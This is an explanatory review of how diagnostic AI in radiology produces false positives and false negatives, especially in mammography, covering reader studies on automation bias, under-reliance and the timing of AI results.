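# Helping radiologists catch false positives and false negatives from diagnostic AI

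## What diagnostic AI shows a radiologist and how it can be wrong

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound, and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Diagnostic AI is software that analyses the same images and shows the radiologist a result, such as a cancer risk score or a circle around a possible lung nodule. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

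Radiologists have had computer-aided detection (CAD) for about thirty years. In CAD, engineers specified the shapes, sizes and textures that the program should look for. Modern products mostly use deep learning, in which the program derives its own features from a large set of example images (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies). Both kinds make mistakes, and the radiologist who signs the report has to catch them. The term "AI result" covers everything the software shows for one examination.

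### How a radiologist reads an examination

An examination is the set of images from one visit. A standard screening mammogram has four images, two of each breast. New examinations join a queue on the workstation, called the worklist, and radiologists conventionally read them in order of arrival. The queue can be long. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports that its hospital had 145,063 chest radiographs in twelve months, about 400 a day. For each examination, the radiologist checks why the referring doctor asked for it, looks through the images, compares them with any earlier ones, and writes a report.

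Nodine and Kundel proposed in 1978 that a reader first compares the whole image with a mental map of normal anatomy, then fixes on suspicious spots, then decides what they are. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* reviews the eye-tracking evidence. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes an experiment in which experienced radiologists noticed more than 70% of abnormalities on X-rays shown for only a fifth of a second.

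Readers also fail at each stage. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, early eye-tracking work on lung nodules found that about 30% of errors were search failures, in which the reader never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the reader looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, and in the remaining 45%, the reader looked for longer but still reached the wrong decision. A well-placed mark could plausibly prevent a search failure, but its effect on a reader who has already studied the spot and dismissed it is less clear.

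### The forms an AI result takes

A triage flag moves examinations with a likely urgent finding to the top of the worklist. It may not show where the finding is. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes how some viewers accept a priority score from the AI, along with a short text giving the reason for the score.

A label sorts the examination into a category. The fracture software in *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* labels the whole examination "Positive", "Doubt" or "Negative". It also draws boxes on the images, with a solid outline where its confidence is 90% or more and a dashed outline where it is 50% to 89%.

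Scores are finer-grained and often come with marks on the image. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) compared two mammography systems. One gives each breast a score from 0 to 100% and adds a heatmap, a coloured overlay, to the image once the score reaches 10%. The other draws a square on every view and colours it from green to red as the risk rises. A mark may show only where a suspected lesion is. For example, the chest software tested in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (Maiter, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) puts a circle at the suspicious place without tracing the lesion's outline.

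Other software measures things such as the diameter of the aorta or the volume of a haemorrhage. A wrong measurement becomes a false positive or a false negative only when the error moves it across a cut-off that changes the diagnosis. Language models can also draft the report text for the radiologist to edit and sign. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, expects drafting to save radiologists more time than detection marks do. A draft can be wrong by describing a finding that isn't there or by leaving out one that is.

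Hospitals also choose whether the radiologist can see the result as soon as they open the images (concurrent reading) or only after they have read the images without AI (second reading).

Most labels and marks depend on a score and a threshold, the value above which the result counts as positive. The same mammogram can therefore be positive or negative depending on the threshold. Imaging Technology News (2025) shows a mammogram that a commercial system placed at intermediate risk. That result is a false positive if the clinic treats intermediate risk as positive, and a correct negative if it does not. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, pooled studies of Transpara, a mammography product that scores up to 10. With the threshold at 3, false positives made up 71.8% of all examinations and false negatives 0.02%. With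 the threshold at 9, the figures were 10.8% and 0.12%.

### False positives, false negatives and marks in the wrong place

A reference standard is the evidence that researchers treat as the truth about a case, such as a biopsy, later imaging or expert consensus. An AI result is a false positive if it reports a finding that is absent by that standard, and a false negative if it misses a lesion or other disease that is present.

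Some findings counted as false positives may be real nodules. In *Deep learning for the detection of benign and malignant pulmonary nodules*, researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen "false positives" from a CT nodule detector and classed 14 as solid nodules that the reference readers had possibly missed. Some false negatives can't be caught with any AI display, because the images show no visible sign of cancer. Interval cancers, for example, are diagnosed between screening rounds, after a mammogram that was read as normal. Of 46 in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 19 had low AI scores. For 12 of those 19, the reviewing radiologists classified the earlier images as truly negative even though they knew about the later cancer.

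False positives and false negatives can be judged for the whole examination, by whether the patient has the disease, or for each lesion, by whether each mark sits on a real lesion and each real lesion has a mark. The same result can be correct at one level and wrong at the other. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* reports scans of a phantom, a physical model that stands in for a patient, with several aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). In one scan, the heatmap covered one aneurysm and missed two others, but the scan still counted as a true positive for triage.

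When software marks the wrong place on an image that shows disease, it makes a false positive and a false negative at once. Maiter and colleagues show a chest radiograph with a cancer in the lower left lung, on which the software circled the end of the first rib instead. In another, the cancer was beside the left hilum, the root of the lung, but the software circled a pacemaker. If each examination were scored only by whether the software marked anything, both cancers would count as detected. Maiter and colleagues counted misplaced marks as negative results. This rule is stricter and more useful, because a radiologist who correctly dismisses the mark on the rib still has to find the cancer.

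Little is known about how often AI marks the wrong location. Zeng and colleagues reviewed seven mammography studies, only one of which examined where the marks were placed. Martiniussen and colleagues found that each of the two systems they tested marked the wrong place in only 1 of 120 cancers. However, they had selected cancers that both systems scored in the top 5%, and the systems may well misplace marks more often on fainter cancers.

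### Inadequate results

Diagnostic AI misses some abnormalities because it wasn't built to detect them. Samsung trained the tool in Maiter and colleagues' study to find lung nodules, which are spots smaller than 30 mm. Of the 34 cancers it missed, 22 were visible on the radiograph, and only about 14% of those were nodules. Most were masses larger than 30 mm, and others appeared as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Someone unfamiliar with the tool would expect it to detect large cancers. Similarly, the chest software in *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* assesses nine types of finding, which don't include rib fractures.

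Problems with the image may also cause errors. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) shows an underexposed radiograph of a normal chest on which the software indicated fluid, consolidation (airspace filled with fluid or pus) and partial collapse. In another patient, the software flagged nothing on a first image that cut off the bases of the lungs, but flagged a suspected nodule on a second image of the bases. A radiologist knows there is no result when the software fails outright, but an apparently normal result from an incomplete image looks like any other normal result.

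### What the software mistakes for disease, and what it misses

A chest radiograph flattens the chest into one picture, so a small round shadow can be a nodule, a nipple, or a blood vessel pointing towards the detector. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues found nipples and blood vessels among their false positives, along with the edges of shoulder blades and breasts. *Navigating the Spectrum* also reports catheters and port needles, which radiologists easily recognise. In *Clinical outcomes and actual consequence of lung nodules incidentally detected*, a "nodule" that the AI scored at 17% turned out on CT to be a dense spot inside a rib. Normal or variant anatomy played a part in 69.9% of the 943 false positives that Maiter and colleagues analysed.

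False marks on mammograms are usually on calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI systems had both scored in the top 5% although no cancer appeared within six years. Calcifications alone accounted for 72% of one system's marks and 68% of the other's. None of the false marks was on a spiculated mass (a lump with spikes radiating from its edge), whereas 29% of the detected cancers in the comparison group had that appearance. On MRI of the brain's arteries, AI can mark harmless variants as aneurysms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows false marks on a funnel-shaped vessel origin and on an artery that splits and rejoins.

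AI tends to miss lesions that are faint, small or right next to another structure. The CT detector most often missed nodules on or near the lining of the lung. *Navigating the Spectrum* reports missed pneumonia behind the heart and near the hilum. In one Swedish study that Zeng and colleagues include, an early version of Transpara missed seven cancers, six of which were spiculated masses in dense breasts. So although a marked spiculated mass deserves attention, one may also be present where there is no mark.

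Human readers struggle in many of the same places. Dense tissue can hide architectural distortion, a subtle pulling of the breast's normal pattern, on one of the two views. *Why we still miss breast cancers* attributes 12–45% of missed breast cancers to this distortion. The overlap is only partial, though, and Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues also show cancers near the hilum that the software marked months before a radiologist reported them. They chose those cases for teaching, so the cases show that the software can help, but not how often.

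### Ten thousand mammograms

Suppose that 10,000 women have a screening mammogram and 60 of them have breast cancer. This rate is close to the 6.2 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 examinations that Martiniussen and colleagues report for Norway. The AI has a sensitivity of 85%, meaning it flags 85% of the women with cancer, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the women without cancer unflagged.

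| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 51 | 994 | 1,045 |
| AI negative | 9 | 8,946 | 8,955 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the software is right in patients already known to have or not have the condition. A radiologist with a result on the screen needs to know how often such a result is wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of positive results that are wrong, here 994 / 1,045, or 95.1%. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of negative results that are wrong, here 9 / 8,955, or 0.10%.

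The false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR) both depend heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. If half of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same software would produce 4,250 correct alarms and 500 false ones, for an FDR of 10.5%. It would also miss 750 cancers among 5,250 negative results, for an FOR of 14.3%.

Real data closely resemble the first case. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied an AI risk model to 114,229 mammograms, 864 of them with cancer. At a threshold that gave 74% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the FDR was 97.8% and the FOR was 0.26%. The negative group contained 223 cancers, and radiologists reading without the AI had recalled 141 of those women for further tests. This suggests that radiologists can find many of the cancers such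 a model misses if they still read the mammograms it labels negative.

Maiter and colleagues evaluated a diagnostic AI product on 5,722 ordinary radiographs from general practice, where the prevalence of cancer was 1.6%. Its sensitivity was 60.9%, within the range of 51% to 79% found in earlier tests, where 75% of the radiographs showed cancer. But 94.4% of its positive results in the general practice radiographs were wrong.

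Radiologists need different support for the two errors. When a false positive comes with a mark, the radiologist knows where to check. Checking is tedious, since in the example about 20 women are flagged for every cancer found, but it is often easy to see what the software marked, such as a nipple or an old calcification. Better marks and better explanations of them cannot help with false negatives, because the missed cancers have no marks. The nine missed cancers are among 8,955 examinations that all look alike on the worklist, about one in 995, and radiologists can find them only by searching every image as if the software were not there.

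### Terms for what the radiologist does with the result

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated result, or the absence of one, instead of searching and judging for oneself. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers described it first. Some writers use "complacency" for trust in a result that shows nothing, but here "automation bias" includes that too. In one mammography experiment, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Under-reliance is the opposite fault, giving a correct AI result less weight than its accuracy warrants. The societies' joint statement calls it algorithmic aversion.

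The correction rate is the share of wrong AI results that the radiologist overrules. A wrongful overrule happens when the radiologist rejects a correct AI result. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) measured corrections of a first reader's errors and counted 13 correct AI cues that the second readers dismissed.

A correction rate alone can mislead badly. In the 10,000-mammogram example, a radiologist who dismissed every flag would correct all 994 false positives but also dismiss 51 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. If she instead accepted those 51 flags, dismissed the 994 false positives and missed the same nine cancers as the AI, she would correct 994 of 1,003 errors, or 99.1%, but none of the false negatives. Studies therefore need to report separate correction rates for false positives and false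 negatives, along with wrongful overrules.

Most such measurements come from reader studies, experiments in which radiologists read a fixed set of cases under different conditions, outside patient care. The cases usually form an enriched test set, which has far more disease or AI errors than routine practice. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a set of 60 mammograms, 14 with a false negative AI result and 14 with a false positive one. At the example's rate of nine missed cancers per 10,000 women, researchers would need about 15,600 consecutive mammograms to collect 14 false negatives, so enrichment is hard to avoid.

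Enriching a study with cancer cases can change how radiologists read. Sossavi and colleagues studied 220 women with 95 cancers between them and weighted the results to a prevalence of 0.6% to estimate screening results. Weighting corrects the proportion of cancers but cannot correct for readers behaving differently when they see cancer every few cases. In the strongly enriched set used in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening readers had on the same examinations.

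## What radiologists do when the AI result is wrong

Radiologists already correct some AI errors without special help, so new support has to improve on that baseline. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a University of Nottingham study, provides the most direct measurement of it. The study tracked readers' eyes while they read mammograms with and without AI.

### The Nottingham eye-tracking experiment

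The ten participants read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial product that outlines suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The screen showed every region that scored 10 or more. Against the reference standard of pathology or three years of follow-up, the AI was right on 32 mammograms (26 with cancer, 6 without) and wrong on 28 (14 missed cancers, 14 false positives).

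As mentioned earlier, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This was for the 14 cancers that the AI missed, so readers went from finding a median of ten to between five and six. AuntMinnie gives a p-value of 0.002. If the statistical test treated each reader as one pair of results, this is the lowest value that ten pairs can produce, which would mean that all ten readers found fewer of these cancers with the AI.

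On the 14 false positives, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. So with the AI result, the median reader corrected 39% of the misses and 39% of the false positives. The first figure is a loss and the second a gain only because unaided readers had done much better on the misses than on the false positives.

The changes in gaze were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false positives, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. AuntMinnie reports the change in duration for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false positives. Correct AI results did not alter fixations, according to the researchers' comments in Hall.

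Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign that readers searched less. But the difference is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which is weak evidence that reduced search explains a 32-percentage-point drop in detection. The median reader missed almost half of the cancers she had found unaided. Some readers probably looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

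### Why readers seemed to handle false positives better

Taib and colleagues conclude that vendors should set their products to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers may dismiss the extra false positives. Hall goes further, telling radiologists that false prompts pose comparatively little risk to their judgment.

That gives the readers too much credit. A specificity of 39% means that the median reader still recalled 61% of these healthy women for further tests, compared with 79% without AI. Recalls also fell for the cancers the AI missed, from 71% to 39%. A general reluctance to recall would produce both drops without any skill at spotting false marks. The gain on false positives would show better judgment only if the same readers still recalled the 26 women whose cancers the AI had marked correctly.

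The scores beside the marks may also have influenced the readers. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI drew three marks, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall, and with AI only two did. A mark with a score of 10% counts as a false positive in the study, but a radiologist could easily find such a low score reassuring. If so, the readers were following the AI on both its false positives and its false negatives.

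Other experiments had mixed results. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%, while mean reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. This is the same direction as in Nottingham. But in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false positives misled less experienced readers. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable when they read alone and 23.3% when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. A chest radiograph experiment at Brown University found that wrong AI results increased both kinds of error. A hospital with trainees on its rota should not assume its readers will ignore false marks.

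### How far the Nottingham figures carry

Every reader in the Nottingham experiment did the unaided session first, and no comparison group read the cases twice without AI. Some of the change could therefore come from seeing the mammograms a second time. The researchers also acknowledge that they had few mammograms with a correct negative result, tested one vendor's product, and recruited readers with little experience with AI.

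The share of wrong AI results in the test set matters more than any of these. Of the 20 negative AI results in the set, 14 were wrong, a false omission rate of 70%. In the example of 10,000 mammograms above, the rate was 0.10%. Readers who trusted negative results as much as is sensible in routine screening would do badly on the Nottingham set. The experiment shows that a negative AI result strongly influences experienced readers, but it cannot show how many cancers a screening programme would miss as a result.

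In the 10,000-mammogram example, the AI missed nine cancers. If radiologists would find 71% of those unaided and 39% with the AI, they would miss about three more cancers when using the AI. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise detection among the 51 cancers it marked by five to six percentage points, which is quite possible. A product could therefore improve screening overall and still cause radiologists to miss cancers they would have caught alone.

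Lowering the threshold for a mark would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but it would also produce more marks and slow reading. In the Nottingham experiment, the median reading took 25 seconds when the screen showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more. Taib and colleagues want fewer misses without more marks, which would require a more accurate product, not just a different threshold.

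### Where readers look

A larger eye-tracking experiment from a year earlier had better results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measures how well readers separate cancers from non-cancers across all possible thresholds. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

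The radiologists took about as long with AI as without it, but their gaze covered less of the breast area: 9.5% with AI and 11.1% without, counting everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. They spent longer on the region of the lesion, 5.4 seconds compared with 4.4, but did not reach it sooner. The benefit seems to have come from studying a suspicious place for longer, which would help with the many errors that readers make after looking at a lesion.

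Gommers and colleagues say that AI made the radiologists' search more efficient, which is true when the AI marks the right place. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. A radiologist who uses the scores this way would also move quickly past a cancer with a low score. Gommers acknowledges this danger but considers it relatively small, because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

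Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* compares the Nottingham result with a study published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. It attributes the contrast to the human reader, but much of the contrast arises because the fall to 39% describes only the cancers that the AI missed, whereas overall detection rates also include the far more numerous cancers that it marked.

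Readers' search behavior in routine screening is harder to predict. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, notes that misses rise as a disease becomes rarer. He puts the prevalence in North American screening at about 0.4%, compared with 50% in the Gommers experiment. Radiologists who hardly ever find a cancer on an unmarked mammogram may come to search such mammograms even less than the participants did.

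### Which false marks a second reader removes

Sossavi and colleagues tested a different arrangement, in which a radiologist reviews a first reader's marks and can confirm them, delete them or add new ones. The first reader was either the AI or one of five radiologists, and four other radiologists served as second readers.

The second readers saw the mammogram with plain boxes centred on the suspected lesions. AI and human boxes looked identical and came without a score, heatmap or lesion type. For half of the cases, the second reader also learned whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist. Nobody had earlier mammograms for comparison. All the second readers had seen a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures.

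How often the radiologists removed a false AI mark depended on what the AI had marked. They removed 63% of the marks on coarse benign calcifications, or macrocalcifications (29 of 46), 46% of those on fine benign calcifications, or microcalcifications (81 of 177), and 21% of those on benign masses (9 of 42). Coarse calcifications often look harmless at a glance, but a benign mass can look much like a cancer. An earlier mammogram showing that the mass had not changed would probably have helped.

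These percentages don't cover missed cancers, for which Sossavi and colleagues report only combined figures for AI and human first readers. The second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%). The 38% is close to the Nottingham figure for missed cancers, even though it includes cancers that human first readers missed.

Second readers were more critical of the AI's reads than of their colleagues'. After accounting for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI left many more false marks to remove, so a high correction rate is a poor reason to choose a product that makes many errors.

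All 13 correct marks that the second readers dismissed came from the AI. The lesions were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. In six cases the reader did not know the marks came from an AI, so open distrust of AI is unlikely to explain those dismissals. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were hard to see, that the boxes fitted them badly, or that the many false marks had overloaded the readers. They also cite evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective screening trial in Sweden, that radiologists who met to settle disagreements gave less weight to an AI flag than to a colleague's.

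### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

Long before deep learning, researchers noticed that readers may be more likely to miss a cancer when the computer fails to mark it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 sets of film mammograms, 30 with cancer, with marks from a CAD program. They chose the cases so that the CAD output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers viewed the same films without CAD. Average sensitivity was lower in the group with CAD, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had failed to mark. The two groups consisted of different people, so a difference in skill could explain part of the gap.

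The average effect of CAD can hide harm to some readers' performance. Alberdi told a conference covered by AuntMinnieEurope that a standard analysis of related data had found no net effect on detection. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) then separated the readers by ability. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancers from normal cases, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. These figures appear in the literature review in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026).

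Roy and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues. Humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. People seem to defer to wrong advice in general, so making radiologists wary of AI in particular may do little to protect them.

The best-known experiment with what looked like modern AI is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists assigned a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of breast findings, to each of 50 mammograms. An interface showed them a suggested category that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

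Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which agrees with the aneurysm experiment. Only five of the 27 radiologists were in the very experienced group, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

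These large falls come from comparing different mammograms. The Nottingham experiment compared the same mammograms with and without AI, which better isolates the AI's effect. A wrong BI-RADS category is also a milder error than a missed cancer when the neighbouring category would lead to the same care.

Later experiments with wrong advice have found smaller effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. Six breast radiologists followed the altered advice 36.1% of the time when they saw it before making their own decision. The least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%, though six readers are too few for a firm comparison. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs before and after seeing AI feedback.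 Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students.

### Giving the AI too little weight

Radiologists can also lose accuracy by giving too little weight to correct AI results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They worked with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without a list of probabilities from CheXpert, an academic AI model. The reference standard was the average judgment of five specialist chest radiologists.

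The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought radiologists' assessments an average of 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI results when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The results also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the performance of those who had been confident, and usually right, that the abnormality was absent.

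To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Their model works with odds, the probability that disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI result) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that AI result is among patients with the disease than among those without it. An ideal reasoner gives both sources full weight, so b and d are both 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance automation neglect.

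An ideal reasoner also calculates the likelihood ratio among patients whose images look the same to her, because she and the AI use the same X-ray. In the model that best fit the data, radiologists skip this step and treat the AI result as independent evidence.

### Counting the same shadow twice

A made-up example shows why that misleads. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a faint shadow in 160 patients, 80 with pneumonia and 80 without, so she puts the probability of pneumonia at 50% for a patient with the shadow. The AI responds to the same shadow, giving a low score to every patient without it and a medium or high score to every patient with it.

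| AI score, patients with the shadow | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | True probability | Treating the AI as independent | Same, with the AI's weight cut to 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 20 | 75% | 96% | 70% |
| Medium | 20 | 60 | 25% | 75% | 57% |

Of the 80 patients with the shadow and a medium score, 20 have pneumonia, so the radiologist should lower her estimate for a patient in this group from 50% to 25%.

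Suppose she instead uses the distribution of scores among all 1,000 patients. Of the 100 patients with pneumonia, 20 (20%) have medium scores, compared with 60 of the 900 without it (6.7%), so medium scores are three times as common in patients with pneumonia. She multiplies her even odds by three and gets a 75% probability of pneumonia. But the score was above "low" only because of the shadow, which she had already taken into account.

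Giving the AI less weight makes the radiologist's error smaller, but her estimate still moves in the wrong direction. With a weight of 0.26, she multiplies her odds by about 1.33 and arrives at 57%, which is higher than her starting estimate when it should be lower. After a high score, the reduced weight does little harm, since she arrives at 70% when the correct probability is 75%.

When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

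Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients would do best if either the radiologist or the AI decided alone, and that AI-assisted radiologists should rarely decide. This seriously challenges the idea of supporting radiologists with AI. But the radiologists in the experiment saw only probabilities from an older academic model, and the researchers estimate that many more patients would benefit from an assisted radiologist if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The experiment also judged accuracy by agreement with expert opinion, since many chest abnormalities have no definitive test. Results varied among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

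### What support has to change

Radiologists follow wrong AI results, yet they also give the AI a quarter of the weight it deserves. These findings are compatible because they come from different sets of cases. The Nottingham figures come from cases in which the AI was wrong, where giving it any weight does harm. Even an ideal reader would miss a few more of those cancers with the AI than without it, because a negative result from a good product is evidence that the patient does not have cancer. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all cases, including the many in which the AI was right and radiologists would have done better by giving it more weight.

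Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI less is therefore a poor remedy. They would dismiss more correct flags as well as wrong ones, because they would be no better at telling them apart. Recalling more women with negative AI results at random would find hardly any cancers.

Support has to help radiologists tell wrong AI results from right ones, so that they correct more errors without overruling more correct results. Sossavi and colleagues came close to this when they told second readers whether the marks came from an AI. They report that the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. These appear to be shares of all readings, not of the first reader's errors, because the test statistic fits 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each. The second readers dismissed six correct AI marks when the source was hidden and seven when it was known. The numbers are small, and most of the additional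 corrections were of false positives.

For cancers the AI misses, the target is the readers' own unaided performance. Without an AI result, the median Nottingham reader found 71% of these cancers, so support that only removed the influence of the AI's negative result would recover 32 percentage points. Finding the remaining 29% would require helping readers search the images.

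## Choosing when the AI result appears

Hiding the AI result while a radiologist searches an image prevents her from being reassured by the absence of a mark. Changing when the result appears could therefore help radiologists find some of the cancers that the Nottingham readers found alone but missed with AI. The main drawback is extra reading time, which varies widely between the options.

| When the AI result appears | False positive AI results | False negative AI results | Reading time |
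|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading, to reorder the worklist | Easy to catch, but other patients wait longer | Still possible to catch, but later | Little change |
| Before reading, to remove examinations | Easy to catch | Impossible to catch | Falls most |
| During reading (concurrent) | Possible to catch, since the mark shows where to check | Harder to catch | Often falls |
| On request | Visible only in cases she asks about | Harder to catch in cases she asks about | Rose in experiments outside radiology |
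| After a recorded first opinion (second reading) | Possible to catch, with her own opinion to compare | About as easy to catch as without AI, if she keeps her first opinion | Usually rises |
| Only when she and the AI disagree | Few reach her | About as easy to catch as without AI | Rises slightly |

### Triage that reorders the worklist

Triage software scores examinations before anyone reads them. In its milder form, it only changes the order in which radiologists read them. A false positive moves to the front of the queue and delays other patients. A false negative leaves an urgent patient further back. This delay could be serious for someone with a brain haemorrhage, but a radiologist still reads the scan and can find the bleeding.

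Triage may also affect how carefully radiologists read, if they can see how the software sorted the examinations. The best evidence on this comes from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in the German breast screening programme (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In this programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference discusses any that either finds suspicious. For each examination, radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support from Vara, which employed some of the researchers. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used this viewer, and the other 201,079 women formed the control group.

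Vara's software tagged 59.4% of the AI group's examinations as "normal" in the worklist. Radiologists still read these, averaging 39 seconds each, compared with 67 seconds for the rest. The tags may not have caused this difference, because clearly normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway. The study had no reading times from the control group.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, they found 25 among the 107,164 examinations that the software classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. Less careful reading of tagged mammograms could explain the lower rate in the AI group, but there were few cancers and the radiologists chose which viewer to use. Among women with normal AI results, radiologists also recalled slightly more in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the control group (10.8 per 1,000),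 whereas complacent readers would be expected to recall fewer.

### Triage that removes examinations

More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists would save a lot of time if they could skip the ones the AI rates least likely to show it. Researchers call this "rule-out". The AI's false positives add no special problem, since a radiologist reads those examinations as usual. But if a skipped examination is a false negative, no radiologist can correct the error, and the cancer goes unnoticed until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

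Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The number of examinations to read would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read every examination.

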